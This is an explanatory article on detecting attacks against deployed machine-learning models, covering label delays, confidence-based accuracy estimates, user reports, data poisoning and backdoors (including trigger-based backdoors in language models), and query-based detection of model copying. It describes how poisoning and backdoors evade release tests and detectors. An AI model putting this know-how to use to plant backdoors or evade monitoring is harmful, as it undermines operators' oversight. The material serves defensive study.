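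The bank can correct for this by comparing payments of the same age. If a day's payments usually lead to 100 disputes within a week, and Monday's led to 167, something has probably changed, because chance alone would normally move the count by about ten. The gang's 200 daily frauds would add the extra 67 if cardholders disputed a third of them in the first week, so the bank needn't wait a month for a first sign of the attack.

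Correcting for missing labels is harder when the model's own decisions determine which cases get labelled. Frauds with low scores never reach the bank's investigators, so the error rate among investigated payments stays the same however many such frauds succeed. Prati and de Faria fill in missing labels with the model's own probabilities until the real ones arrive. If the model gives each of the gang's 200 frauds a 3% chance of being fraudulent, this method counts them as six frauds. They show that the method's bias depends on how accurate those probabilities are. In some of their experiments with delayed labels in real settings, the method recovered the proportion of positives that the model found, but it only partly corrected other measures.

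Random checks avoid this bias, but investigators who called the cardholders behind 1,000 randomly chosen payments a day would reach one of the gang's victims only about once every five days. A single fraud with a low score might be worth investigating, but it would not look like an attack.

Some predictions never get a correct label. If a cardholder overlooks a fraudulent charge, the bank counts its classifier's mistake as a correct answer. Disputes also can't show whether the bank was right to decline a payment, because the payment never happened. Similarly, lenders can't observe whether the applicants they refuse would have repaid. An attack that made a model decline honest customers might therefore show up in complaints before it affected any official error rate.

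Checks that need no labels only partly cover the blind period before labels arrive. Solozobov added artificial changes to a public set of about 590,000 card transactions and simulated blind periods of 30 to 180 days. When the inputs had shifted, a combination of label-free checks detected the changes in every blind period, whether or not the relation between inputs and fraud had also changed. The combination never detected a change in that relation alone.

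### Estimating accuracy from confidence

Some monitoring tools estimate accuracy from the model's confidence. If a well-calibrated model gives 1,000 answers with 90% confidence, about 900 of them should be right, so the average confidence predicts the accuracy. Solozobov notes that this method fails under concept drift, usually by overestimating accuracy.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proposed a method that doesn't take the model's confidence at face value. They call it average thresholded confidence, or ATC:

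1. On labelled data from before deployment, measure the error rate, for example 5%.
2. Find the confidence level that 5% of those cases fall below, for example 0.62.
3. In current traffic, count the cases below 0.62. If there are 12%, estimate the error rate as 12%.

ATC's estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods on images and text that had changed in ways unrelated to any attack, such as added blur or photographs from new places. But the paper also proves that no method of this kind can work for every change, because the same inputs are compatible with many different sets of correct answers. Every estimate therefore depends on an assumption about what has changed.

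Adversarial examples can violate that assumption. Suppose they make up 10% of traffic, and the model answers all of them wrongly but with high confidence. The model's true accuracy falls from 95% to 85.5%. ATC counts 95% of the normal cases and all of the adversarial ones as correct, so the marketplace would see its estimated accuracy rise from 95% to 95.5%.

Ordinary image classifiers behave roughly this way under some attacks. *Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues, 2022) compared 71 classifiers trained to resist adversarial examples with ordinary versions of the same designs. Under projected gradient descent, an attack that repeatedly adjusts an image to increase the model's error, the ordinary classifiers tended to be more confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones. The resistant classifiers made fewer mistakes and were less confident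 in them. But for kinds of attack they hadn't seen in training, their confidence was about as poor a guide to errors as the ordinary models' confidence.

An attacker can also manipulate a model's confidence directly. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) describes an attack on models that answer questions about images. Without knowing which answers are right, the attacker lowers the model's confidence where it was high and raises it where it was low. After the attack, a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one in only 26% to 46% of comparisons, depending on the model and data. Chance would give 50%.

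Neither experiment tested ATC, and its estimate would depend on how the attack worked. ATC counts how many answers have scores below a threshold, so an attack that raised some scores and lowered as many others might leave the estimate unchanged. An attack that stopped as soon as the model's answer changed would leave many inputs close to the boundary between two answers, where confidence is low, so ATC might estimate lower accuracy. An attacker could usually prevent this by altering the input a little further, so a high estimate isn't evidence that no attack is happening.

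A small number of true labels makes such estimates much safer. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) extends Podkopaev and Ramdas's test to use unlabelled traffic as well. A second model predicts the missing labels, and the cases with true labels show how much error its predictions introduce. Suppose the marketplace's model disagrees with the second model on 6% of 100,000 unlabelled listings. On 1,000 labelled listings, the two disagree on 5.5%, but the marketplace model's true error rate is 5%. The disagreement rate therefore overstates the error rate by half a point, so the corrected estimate for all traffic is 5.5%.

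The limit on false alarms holds even if the second model is poor, whereas label-free tests need assumptions about calibration that are hard to verify. But the labelled cases must be a random sample of the same traffic, and the bank's investigated payments are not. Also, if an adversarial example fools both models into giving the same wrong answer, the unlabelled traffic adds no evidence of the attack.

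### What users report

Some organisations depend on users to report errors, which requires no sampling plan. One speech researcher's team, for example, learned about errors from its clients. These reports are a biased sample because people report errors that they notice and that hurt them. An attacker who benefits from a wrong answer has good reason not to report it.

| Model's answer | Who benefits | Who might report it |
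|---|---|---|
| Accepts a stolen card | The thief | The cardholder, on seeing the statement |
| Declines an honest customer | Perhaps someone who poisoned the model | The customer, often at once |
| Rates malware as harmless | The malware's author | A victim who notices the damage |
| Answers 50,000 queries correctly for someone copying it | The copier | Nobody |

The last row also applies to error rates. Neither outcomes nor complaints will reveal an exploratory attack if the model gives correct answers throughout, as it can.

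The best measurements of user reporting come from research on phishing. In *Phishing in Organizations*, Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021) followed 14,773 employees of a large company for 15 months. The company sent them simulated phishing emails at random times and added a button to its email program for reporting suspicious messages. Employees could also use the button to report real phishing that had got past the company's filter, so their reports helped identify the filter's errors.

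About 10% of the reports of simulated emails arrived within five minutes of delivery, 20% within 15 minutes, and 30% to 40% within 30 minutes. The researchers estimated that if a campaign targeted 100 employees, between 8 and 25 would report it, one of them within five minutes "with high probability". If employees report independently, the probability of a report within five minutes is about 57% with 8 reports and 93% with 25.

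Of all the reports, 68% were accurate, or 79% if reports of spam count as correct. To deal with the inaccurate ones, the company passed reports through a second automatic filter. Excluding the simulations, employees reported 7,191 emails, and staff had to judge only 689 of them, or about 1.5 a day. In the last five months, employees made 918 reports of real phishing. The researchers searched for similar messages and linked these reports to 252 large campaigns with a total of 28,830 emails.

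This is strong evidence that reports can reveal an attack on many people, but not that they can reveal an attack on one. Employees who often used computers reported 22% of the simulated emails they received, compared with 10.2% for those who seldom used computers and 7.6% for those who used only specialised software. At a 10% reporting rate, the chance of at least one report is 99.5% if 50 people receive the email, 65% if ten do, and 10% if only one does.

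People who fell for a simulated phishing email, for example by entering a password, were particularly unlikely to report it, and only 6% did so immediately. A mass phishing campaign fails because other recipients recognise it, but only the cardholder can notice when a thief uses a stolen card.

The number of reports can also change when the number of errors doesn't. In the phishing study, employees who received thanks or confirmation for a correct report went on to report more. An organisation that improves its complaints form may also see a rise that looks like an attack. Even a correct complaint doesn't identify the cause. Naveed and colleagues point out that a visible fault can begin in the incoming data, the model, the servers or the software that uses the model's answers. Attackers can also file complaints, as in the earlier example of a gang disputing its own purchases.

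### A public failure and a private one

Two well-known attacks show how much detection depends on who sees a model's mistakes. On 23 March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that talked with people on Twitter and learned from the conversations. Within hours, some users had deliberately got it to produce racist and otherwise abusive messages. Other users and journalists noticed almost immediately, because Tay posted the messages in public. Microsoft took it offline after about 16 hours and later blamed a coordinated attack. Any reader could tell that the messages were unacceptable without calculating an error rate or waiting for a label, and many were offended enough to say so.

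In the other case, two fraudsters in China deceived a facial-recognition system that controlled access to a tax service in Shanghai. They bought other people's photographs and personal details, turned the photographs into videos of moving faces, and used modified phones to feed the videos to the system in place of the camera's picture. They used these identities to register a shell company and issue false tax invoices worth about 500 million yuan (roughly $76 million).

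The scheme began in 2018 and became public in early 2021 through the prosecution in Shanghai. The authorities may have become suspicious well before then, but press accounts describe a criminal case and mention no alarm from the recognition system. The fraudsters had no reason to report that the system had accepted the wrong face, and the people whose photographs they used weren't there to see it. Unless someone investigated a login afterwards, the system's operators would have had no label for it, or would have counted it as a successful identification.

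## Which kinds of poisoning show up in monitoring

The fraudsters in Shanghai only had to deceive a finished model, whereas someone who poisons a model must first get data into the organisation's training file. The data stays there until the next retraining, so the organisation has several chances to find it. Mink and colleagues expected accuracy figures or complaints to reveal poisoning. Experiments support this for attacks meant to do broad damage, but not for attacks on a few chosen inputs.

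### From the training file to live answers

Suppose the online marketplace retrains its classifier every week on newly labelled listings, and some of those listings are poisoned. Staff could notice at three places:

1. The new training batch. Before retraining, software can compare the batch with earlier ones, using the drift checks described above, or screen each record. Training data comes with labels, so these checks can cover the labels as well as the inputs.
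2. The accuracy test before release. The marketplace runs the retrained classifier on labelled listings that it kept out of training, and releases the classifier only if it does about as well as the current one.
3. Live errors after release. Outcomes and complaints show which answers were wrong.

A check on the training batch can keep poisoned data out of the model, and the release test can keep a poisoned model from reaching customers. Errors in live use appear too late to prevent either problem, and they may be hard to trace. The imaginary bank retrains its classifier every day, so by the time a dispute arrives three weeks later, the bank has replaced the classifier about 20 times. To find the cause, the bank would need to have kept the old classifiers and their training data.

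### A spam filter that learned to reject ordinary words

In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, attacked SpamBayes, a free filter with more than 700,000 downloads. SpamBayes gives each word a score based on how often it appears in spam and in legitimate mail:

score = a / (a + b)

where a is the proportion of spam that contains the word and b is the proportion of legitimate mail that does. The filter then adjusts the scores of rare words and combines the most telling scores in a message.

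The attacker sends emails containing tens of thousands of ordinary words. The organisation correctly labels these emails as spam and trains on them, which raises the score of every word they contain. For example, a word that appears in 20 of 5,000 legitimate emails and 5 of 5,000 spam emails has a score of 0.2. After 101 attack emails, it appears in 106 of 5,101 spam emails, and its score before the adjustment is 0.84.

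With 101 attack emails added to 10,000 ordinary ones, a share of 1%, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate mail. A release test would immediately show a loss that large, and users would notice that they were missing mail. The training batch would also look strange because the attack emails were so long. At a share of 2%, they contained about 6.4 times as many words as all the other messages together.

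Nelson and colleagues also tried screening each email before training. For each one, their software trained a small filter on 20 messages, with and without the new email, and compared the two versions on 50 other messages. It repeated this five times. Every kind of attack email made the filter misjudge an average of at least 6.8 more legitimate messages, compared with at most 4.4 for ordinary spam. In this small preliminary test, the method found every attack email and raised no false alarms. But it would take a lot of computing at scale, since a bank with a million payments a day would have to train at least five million small models daily.

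### How small a loss the release test can show

Few attacks ruin a model as thoroughly as that one did. Suppose the marketplace tests its classifier on 10,000 listings and the classifier gets 95% of them right. The standard error of that figure is

√(0.95 × 0.05 / 10,000) ≈ 0.0022, or 0.22 percentage points

Two standard errors are about 0.44 percentage points, so a retrained classifier that scores 94.7% may be just as good as its predecessor. One changed answer moves accuracy by 0.01 points, so an attacker would have to turn about 44 correct answers into wrong ones before the loss stood out from random variation.

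The marketplace can compare the classifiers more precisely by running both on the same listings, because then only the listings that exactly one classifier gets right add noise. If there are 100 such listings, and chance alone decides which classifier gets each one right, the difference between the two scores has a standard deviation of √100 = 10 answers. Two standard deviations are 20 answers, or 0.2 points.

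Neither test can detect a single changed answer, and a larger test set makes this harder, just as a single hostile input is harder to detect in a larger batch.

### The share of poison is a poor guide to the damage

In some recent experiments, poisoning reduced accuracy so much that any release test would catch it. In *Detecting and Preventing Data Poisoning Attacks on AI Models* (2025), for example, an insurance-fraud model's accuracy fell from 97.2% to 74.5%. Other experiments produced much smaller losses, and the amount of poisoned data does not always explain the difference.

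Khan and Abusager (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, gave wrong labels to a random 5%, 10% or 20% of the images used to train three simple classifiers. They used two datasets, MNIST's handwritten digits and Fashion-MNIST's images of clothing. At 20%, logistic regression's accuracy on digits fell from 90.1% to 83.0%. A random forest, which combines the answers of many decision trees, never lost more than 0.75 points. A loss that small would not stand out on test sets of 2,000 images, but it also means the attack largely failed. An attacker can't make a model worse in general without lowering its accuracy.

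In *Gray-Box Poisoning of Continuous Malware Ingestion Pipelines*, Dolejš, Jureček and Lórencz (2026) poisoned a malware detector that learns from a feed of new files. They altered real malware so that it still worked but a stand-in model rated it as more harmless, and they assumed that the detector's owner would label it harmless.

| | Before | 2.85% poison, lightly altered | 6.73% poison, heavily altered |
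|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 95.8% | 92.6% | 95.6% |
| Malware caught | 94.7% | 86.0% | 93.1% |
| Harmless files flagged | 3.2% | 0.9% | 2.0% |
| AUC | 0.992 | 0.992 | 0.992 |

The smaller dose did more damage. Dolejš and colleagues suggest this is because lightly altered files lie closer to the boundary between malware and harmless files, and so influence it more.

The table also shows how an organisation could watch the wrong figure. After the more damaging attack, the detector missed 14% of malware instead of 5%, but it flagged fewer harmless files, so a company that relied on complaints about false alarms might have thought the detector had improved. The AUC hardly changed because the detector still ranked malware above harmless files about as well as before, but the score a file needed to count as malware had risen from 0.60 to 0.79.

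Screening the batch worked well against the heavily altered files. Three models, each trained on different features of separate data, judged every file, and the system accepted only files on which all three models agreed. This kept out 95.6% of the poisoned files but also 15.5% of the clean files.

When errors set off an alarm, it may not lead staff to the poisoned records. *Online AutoML* (2026) reports tests of EDDM, which tracks the gaps between errors, on a model for networks of internet-connected devices. The researchers gave some samples false labels, but the alarms did not clearly overlap with those samples.

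### One wrong answer

Nelson and colleagues also designed a targeted attack, in which a contractor who wants to keep a rival's bid from reaching a customer sends the customer spam containing words likely to appear in the bid. In the experiment, when the attacker guessed 30% of the words correctly, 300 attack emails changed the filter's classification of 60% of the 20 target emails. The screening method that had found every dictionary email could not distinguish these emails from ordinary spam, because it measured how much an email worsened the filtering of mail the organisation already had, and this attack affects a message that has yet to arrive.

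In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured how reliable targeted poisoning attacks are on CIFAR-10's photographs. They used gradient matching, which alters training images to push the model towards a wrong answer for one chosen test image. The alterations were too small for a person to see, and the labels stayed correct. They altered 1% of the training images and tried to make the model mistake each of 100 aeroplane photographs for each of the nine other kinds of object. They trained eight models for each combination of photograph and wrong answer.

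The attack succeeded 79% of the time on average. It worked every time for 59% of the combinations, but less than 40% of the time for 17% of them. These figures are for a strong attacker who knows the training data, the model's design and how it is trained.

Such an attack leaves little evidence at any of the three places. Staff checking the batch would see normal images with correct labels. In the release test, the model would get at most one extra answer wrong, and only if the target happened to be in the test set. After release, the model might make a single error, which someone would have to notice and report.

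Xu and colleagues suggest protecting the most vulnerable inputs instead. Inputs that a model often gets wrong during ordinary training are easier to poison. The attack succeeded on these about 94% of the time. On inputs the model consistently got right, the success rate was as low as 47% for some wrong answers. An organisation could list the vulnerable inputs that matter most to it and check them whenever it retrains the model.

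A targeted attack on a whole group of inputs is easier to find. Suppose 50 of the 10,000 test listings come from one of the marketplace's categories, and poisoning makes the classifier get about half of those 50 wrong. Overall accuracy falls by about 0.2 percentage points, which random variation could explain, but accuracy in that category falls from 95% to 50%.

### Backdoors on clean and triggered inputs

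Khan and Abusager tested backdoors on the same classifiers. They added a small white square to the corner of some training images and labelled those images as class 0. They measured accuracy on clean images and how often adding the square to other images made the classifier label them as class 0. The table compares this attack with random false labels, with 5% of the training data poisoned in each case.

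| Images and classifier | Accuracy lost to false labels | Clean accuracy lost to the backdoor | Backdoor success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, logistic regression | 2.4 points | None | 98.6% |
| Digits, linear support vector machine | 2.8 points | 0.7 points | 99.6% |
| Digits, random forest | 0.6 points | None | 100% |
| Clothing, logistic regression | 1.9 points | 0.7 points | 96.7% |
| Clothing, linear support vector machine | 5.2 points | 0.5 points | 99.3% |
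| Clothing, random forest | 0.7 points | None | 99.2% |

With 2,000 test images, two standard errors are between 1.0 and 1.9 points, depending on the classifier. False labels lowered accuracy by more than that in four of the six rows, and the backdoor did so in none. A backdoor had a larger effect than two standard errors only at a 20% share, when it lowered one classifier's accuracy on clothing by 3.3 points.

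Backdoors in text classifiers behave similarly. *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (2025) describes an attack that poisons texts but leaves their labels correct. Clean accuracy stayed near 90% at every poison share from 0.5% to 10%. The backdoor worked almost every time on film reviews at a share of 1% or 2%, but only about 60% of the time on hate speech even at 10%. *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (2025) argues that tracking concept drift does not directly address many poisoning attacks, because they don't change a model's performance in validation.

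A bank's records are tables, where an odd combination of values might reveal poisoning. Tajalli, Koffas and Picek (2025), in *CatBack*, designed a backdoor that is harder to spot in such data. They convert categories into numbers according to how common each one is, calculate a single small change that can be added to any row, and keep every value within the limits of its column. The poisoned rows therefore differ from one another. The attack succeeded up to 100% of the time, including on a commercial Google service, and evaded the common outlier detectors they tried. However, it requires full access to the training data, which a bank's customers do not have.

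In the earlier example, a gang's accomplices taught the bank's classifier that payments of €437.50 at one web shop were safe. Suppose the shop handles 1,000 of the bank's million daily payments. A random test set of 10,000 payments would include about ten from the shop, and probably none for €437.50.

The bank has a better chance of detecting the backdoor from live errors, but only once the gang uses it repeatedly. If the gang charges 200 stolen cards a day at the shop, the 67 extra early disputes in the earlier example all concern that shop, which would normally have 0.1. A gang that used the backdoor once would add only one dispute.

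### Two hundred and fifty documents

Language models learn from text that companies collect from the public web, where anyone can publish. In October 2025, a team mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute reported the largest experiment until then on poisoning this stage of training (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). The team trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) and hid 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training text. Each document began with normal text, followed by a trigger phrase and random gibberish.

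With 250 poisoned documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and wrote normally without it. The attack failed with 100. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect them.

An attacker therefore needs a roughly constant number of documents, while their share falls as the training data grows. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the text for the smallest models and 0.00016% for the largest. By the 1/e² rule, a statistical comparison would need nearly 500 times as much text to detect the smaller share. A filter that checked each document separately might find these, because long runs of gibberish are rare in ordinary text, but other backdoors need not look so odd. In a second experiment, the trigger made a model switch from English to German.

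Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the later training that adapts a model to particular tasks. They taught a model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. Without the trigger, the model still refused, and it scored about the same as an unpoisoned model on standard benchmarks, so a release test would not have revealed the poisoning.

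The study did not show that the backdoors planted in the first stage would last. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor, and the researchers did not test whether any of them would survive the training companies use to make a model helpful and safe.

### What the proofs about undetectable backdoors cover

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that some backdoors can escape any practical examination of the model. In its example, a bank pays a dishonest outside company to train a loan classifier. The company keeps a secret key that lets it tell any applicant how to change a few details, such as the last digits of the loan amount, so that the classifier approves the loan.

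Their first method works on any classifier. The company adds a hidden component that checks the input for a valid digital signature, which anyone can verify but only the holder of a key can produce. If the component finds one, it changes the classifier's answer. Without the key, nobody with realistic computing power can find even one input on which the altered and original classifiers differ, so an accuracy test of any size would miss the change. The proof relies on a standard assumption in cryptography, that one-way functions (easy to calculate but infeasible to reverse) exist. It covers a bank that can only query the classifier. A bank that inspected the code might recognise the signature check.

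The second method hides the backdoor even from someone who has the whole model and its training data. The company runs the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers it uses. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that the backdoor stays hidden in two simple kinds of neural network. The proofs assume that certain mathematical problems are too hard to solve in practice, including problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that some modern encryption also relies on.

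Both methods require control of the training, so a customer who only contributes data to a bank could not use them. Goldwasser and colleagues thought backdoors planted by poisoning would probably not meet their definition of undetectable, because statistical methods can find traces of them. The proofs also cover only examination of the model, not the results of its decisions. If the applicants who bought approval never repay, the bank will still see the unpaid loans.

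Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved that an attacker who only chooses the labels of training examples can't plant a trigger rule in a model that no one else can recover. A defender who has the model and as many labelled examples, with and without the trigger, can repeat the training and learn the rule too. This helps an organisation reconstruct a backdoor after an incident, when it has examples of triggered inputs, but doesn't help it discover that a backdoor exists.

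### When poisoning damages the yardstick

Khan and Abusager tested poisoned models on clean data with correct labels, as did Dolejš and colleagues. An organisation may not have such data, because its test cases often come from the same source as its training data.

Suppose the marketplace takes labels from users' reports, and a gang reports its rivals' permitted listings as prohibited, so that 200 of the 10,000 test listings have false labels. A classifier trained on clean data gets 95% of all the listings right, but the test counts its correct answers on the mislabelled listings as errors. A poisoned classifier repeats all 200 false labels and gets about 94% of the rest right.

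| Classifier | True accuracy | Accuracy on the contaminated test |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on clean data | 95.0% | 93.2% |
| Trained on poisoned data | 92.1% | 94.1% |

The marketplace would prefer the poisoned classifier. To avoid this, it needs test listings that its own staff have labelled, and it has to replace those listings as sellers' habits change.

Malware researchers have a similar problem because many of them take labels from antivirus programs. Lan, Demetrio and colleagues showed that an attacker can add small malicious-looking patterns to harmless Android apps so that antivirus programs label them as malware. If researchers use those labels for both training and test sets, the same errors may appear in both.

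Poisoning can also shift a sliding reference window, which takes in poisoned data that the organisation has already accepted. Comparing each new model only with the last one has a similar weakness, because a series of small drops in performance may never produce a large difference between consecutive models. NIST describes this risk in industrial plants, where engineers retrain attack detectors on recent sensor readings because the readings drift naturally. This lets an attacker influence what the detectors learn to accept.

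Even comparing data with a clean reference can fail to detect poisoning if the attacker limits how far the data departs from that reference. *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (2026) describes an attack on a model that predicts the results of an agent's actions. A detector compared new training data with a clean model's predictions and added up the deviations over time. It caught aggressive poisoning but worked less reliably when the attack kept the deviations close to normal.

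### False reports to Gmail and mutant files on VirusTotal

Gmail learns partly from users who mark messages as spam or "not spam". Bursztein (2018), who led Google's anti-abuse research, wrote in *Attacks against machine learning* that advanced spammer groups regularly reported huge numbers of spam emails as "not spam". Google counted at least four large campaigns between late November 2017 and early 2018. The spammers were trying to move the filter's boundary so that more of their mail would get through.

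Bursztein does not say how Google spotted the campaigns or whether any of them affected the filter. The article's advice is mainly about the period before release. It recommends limiting how much of the training data a small group of users or internet addresses can supply, running the new filter alongside the old one on the same traffic, and requiring the new filter to pass a test on a carefully chosen set of normal messages and known attacks.

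The other case does have a recorded discovery. VirusTotal is a website where people upload suspicious files for many antivirus programs to check, and security companies use the results. *VirusTotal Poisoning* (2023), an entry in AVID's database of AI failures, describes the incident. PromptRiskDB, another collection of cases, dates it to January 2020.

Researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one family of ransomware, malicious software that locks files and demands payment. They found that someone had uploaded many samples of that family to the site within a short time. The samples' code was 74% to 98% similar, and all had the same compile time, the recorded time the program was built. Someone had used a tool called metame to produce many mutated versions of one file.

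According to *added VirusTotal case-study*, an early text of the case, most of the mutants would not run. Several antivirus companies still began to classify them as the ransomware, so the mutants contaminated the data that models use to recognise that family.

McAfee's researchers found the poisoning by noticing a change in the number of reports about one family, a drift check on one slice of the data, and not through a fall in any model's accuracy. The uploader made the poisoning easy to spot by submitting so many near-copies at once.

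### How far poisoning deserves its reputation

Availability poisoning is known as the detectable kind, and this is accurate if the organisation has clean test data and checks each kind of error separately. NIST agrees that standard performance measures usually reveal it. But a gang that wants its own frauds accepted has no reason to damage the classifier for everyone else, so it would choose a targeted attack or a backdoor. Until the gang has exploited that attack many times, accuracy tracking is little better at detecting it than at detecting subtle evasion.

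Unlike evasion, poisoning works only after the attacker's data enters the training file, so the organisation can examine the file before retraining and again after an incident. The VirusTotal mutants were discovered at this stage. A few hundred well-disguised records among millions could still go unnoticed.

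## Finding repeated probing and model copying in query records

Copying a model doesn't change its training data or its answers, so the checks described so far have little to measure. But it usually takes thousands of queries, which is why Mink and colleagues expected exploratory attacks to show up in monitoring. The repetition is much easier to see in a single account's history than in a company's total traffic.

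### One shop among thousands

Suppose the fraudster from the earlier example, who poses as an online shop, requests the 50,000 scores over 30 days, while the imaginary bank handles 30 million payments. The fraudster's requests make up about 0.17% of traffic, so a drift check on all traffic would show no property changing in frequency by more than about 0.17 percentage points. Accuracy tracking would not reveal the attack either, because the fraudster charges no cards and the requests never get true labels.

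Every query from the fraudster's own account is part of the attack. The account requests about 1,670 scores a day and charges no cards, whereas an ordinary shop charges most of the cards it asks the bank to score. The bank could find the fraudster by comparing the number of score requests with the number of charges for each account, without any statistical test.

A simple limit on the number of requests would work less well, because a supermarket chain might legitimately send 50,000 in a morning. Many companies that sell access to a model never learn what their customers do with the answers, so they have no second count to compare and have to look for signs of an attack in the queries themselves.

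### How many queries each attack needs

In *PRADA* (2018), Juuti, Szyller and colleagues copied two image classifiers, one for handwritten digits and one for German traffic signs. In most of their attacks, the attacker sends a few real images and trains a substitute model on the classifier's answers. The attacker then uses the substitute to design new images that should be especially informative, sends them, retrains the substitute, and repeats the cycle several times. The attacks used between 1,600 and 10,000 queries. Hiding the classifier's confidence scores hardly reduced the accuracy of the copies, so a company can't prevent copying by returning only the predicted class.

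Preparing an adversarial example by trial and error can take even more queries. In *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) attacked a CIFAR-10 classifier that returned only its answer. To make it mistake a dog for a ship, for example, the attacker starts with a picture of a ship and gradually changes it to look like the dog, checking at each step that the classifier still answers "ship". An efficient version, the Boundary Attack, needed an average of 14,720 queries per image. Another, NES, queries many slightly altered copies of each image to estimate which change would help most, and needed 325,200.

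An attacker may need only one query to test whether a particular record was in the training data. Models are often more confident about records they were trained on, so the attacker can send the record and check the confidence score. If the model returns only its answer, the attacker can send altered copies to see how much the record can change before the answer changes, which takes more queries.

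| What the attacker does | Target | Queries to the target |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the model | Digit classifier | 1,600 to 10,000 |
| Copies the model | Traffic-sign classifier | 6,680 to 10,000 |
| Prepares one adversarial example, seeing only answers | CIFAR-10 classifier | 14,720 or 325,200 on average |
| Prepares one adversarial example with NES, seeing probabilities | Digit classifier | Several thousand |
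| Prepares one adversarial example with NES, seeing probabilities | Traffic-sign classifier | Several hundred |
| Tests whether one record was in the training data | A model that returns its confidence | As few as one |
| Prepares an adversarial example on another model | Any | None until the attack itself |

Query records therefore don't help against an attacker who prepares adversarial examples on another model or tests only a few inputs. But the other model may be a copy of the target. An attacker who has copied the digit classifier with 1,600 queries can prepare any number of adversarial examples without querying the original again, so a company that stops the copying also makes later evasion harder.

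### Distances that are too regular

Juuti and colleagues designed their detector, PRADA, to find model extraction from the distances between one customer's queries. It doesn't judge whether any single image looks suspicious. For each customer, the software takes these steps:

1. When a new image arrives, it finds the closest earlier image that received the same answer, and records the distance between the two.
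2. It keeps the new image for later comparisons, unless the image is unusually close to one it has already kept.
3. Once it has more than 100 distances, it discards any that are more than three standard deviations from their mean.
4. It tests whether the remaining distances follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and raises an alarm if they fit it badly.

The last step uses the Shapiro-Wilk statistic:

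W = (Σ aᵢ × x₍ᵢ₎)² / Σ (xᵢ − x̄)²

Here x₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest distance, x̄ is the average distance, and the constants aᵢ reflect where sorted values from a normal distribution are expected to fall. W is close to 1 when the distances fit a normal distribution well. PRADA raises an alarm when W falls below a threshold the company chooses.

The method assumes that honest customers' images differ from one another haphazardly. Distances between random points roughly follow a normal distribution, and Juuti and colleagues expected distances between honest queries to do the same. Computer-generated attack images tend to have much more regular distances. In one of the attacks, each new digit differs from an earlier one by 0.1 in every pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, except where pixels were already completely black or white. A digit has 784 pixels, so the distance is almost always about √784 ×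 0.1 = 2.8, and hundreds of these queries produce a tall spike at that value instead of a bell curve.

The table shows how many queries each attack sent before PRADA raised an alarm. The thresholds are values of W.

| Attack | Queries in full attack (digits / signs) | Digits, threshold 0.96 | Signs, threshold 0.87 | Signs, threshold 0.94 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small fixed steps from real images | 1,600 / 6,680 | 120 | 430 | 430 |
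| Larger steps in several directions | 1,600 / 6,680 | 130 | Missed | 440 |
| Changes of colour | Not tested / 6,680 | Not tested | 550 | 440 |
| Random images, then a search for the boundary between answers | 10,000 / 10,000 | 5,560 | 5,020 | 5,020 |

Most alarms came soon after the attacker switched from real or random images to designed ones. In the tests on digit images, PRADA stopped two of the attacks after less than a tenth of their queries. The attack that began with 2,500 or more random images got halfway through its queries, but it was a slow way to copy this kind of model.

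There were no false alarms with digits, or with signs at a threshold of 0.87. Raising the threshold for signs to 0.94 caught the missed attack and caused false alarms in 0.1% of cases. That rate excludes one realistic kind of customer, a self-driving car that photographs the same sign repeatedly as it approaches. Its images come in clusters of near-copies, so the distances between them don't form a bell curve, and they set off many false alarms at 0.94. Juuti and colleagues concluded that PRADA might not be usable in every deployment.

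The false-alarm rates are also per block of 50 queries, not per customer. At a threshold of 0.90, the rate for signs was 0.6%. An honest customer who sent 6,000 queries would fill 120 blocks and set off about 0.7 false alarms on average, so a company that automatically closed accounts after an alarm would lose many honest customers.

PRADA detects model copying only indirectly, by detecting the images an attacker designs. Juuti and colleagues studied attackers who have few real images and must generate the rest. An attacker with a large collection of real photographs could send only those, and the distances between them might resemble the distances between any other customer's images.

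### Queries that closely resemble earlier ones

Someone who prepares an adversarial example by trial and error sends the same picture again and again with tiny changes. The detector that Chen and colleagues built looks for these near-copies in each account's history:

1. A second neural network converts each image into a list of 256 numbers. Chen and colleagues trained it to produce similar lists for images that look alike to a person, even after someone has rotated or brightened one of them.
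2. The software finds the 50 earlier images in the account's history that are closest to the new one, and averages their distances from it.
3. If the average is below a threshold, it reports an attack and clears the history, and the company can close the account.

The threshold was set so that the detector would flag 0.1% of CIFAR-10's training images if one customer sent all of them in random order.

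| Attack | Average queries per adversarial example | Average detections |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 14,720 | 288 |
| NES | 325,200 | 6,377 |

Both attacks caused about one detection for every 51 queries. This is close to the highest rate possible, because the detector needs 50 earlier images for its comparison and starts again after each detection. An attacker who lost an account at each detection would need about 290 accounts to prepare one adversarial example with the Boundary Attack. Chen and colleagues also tested versions of NES that disguised each query by changing its brightness, angle or other properties, and these still caused at least 100 detections on average.

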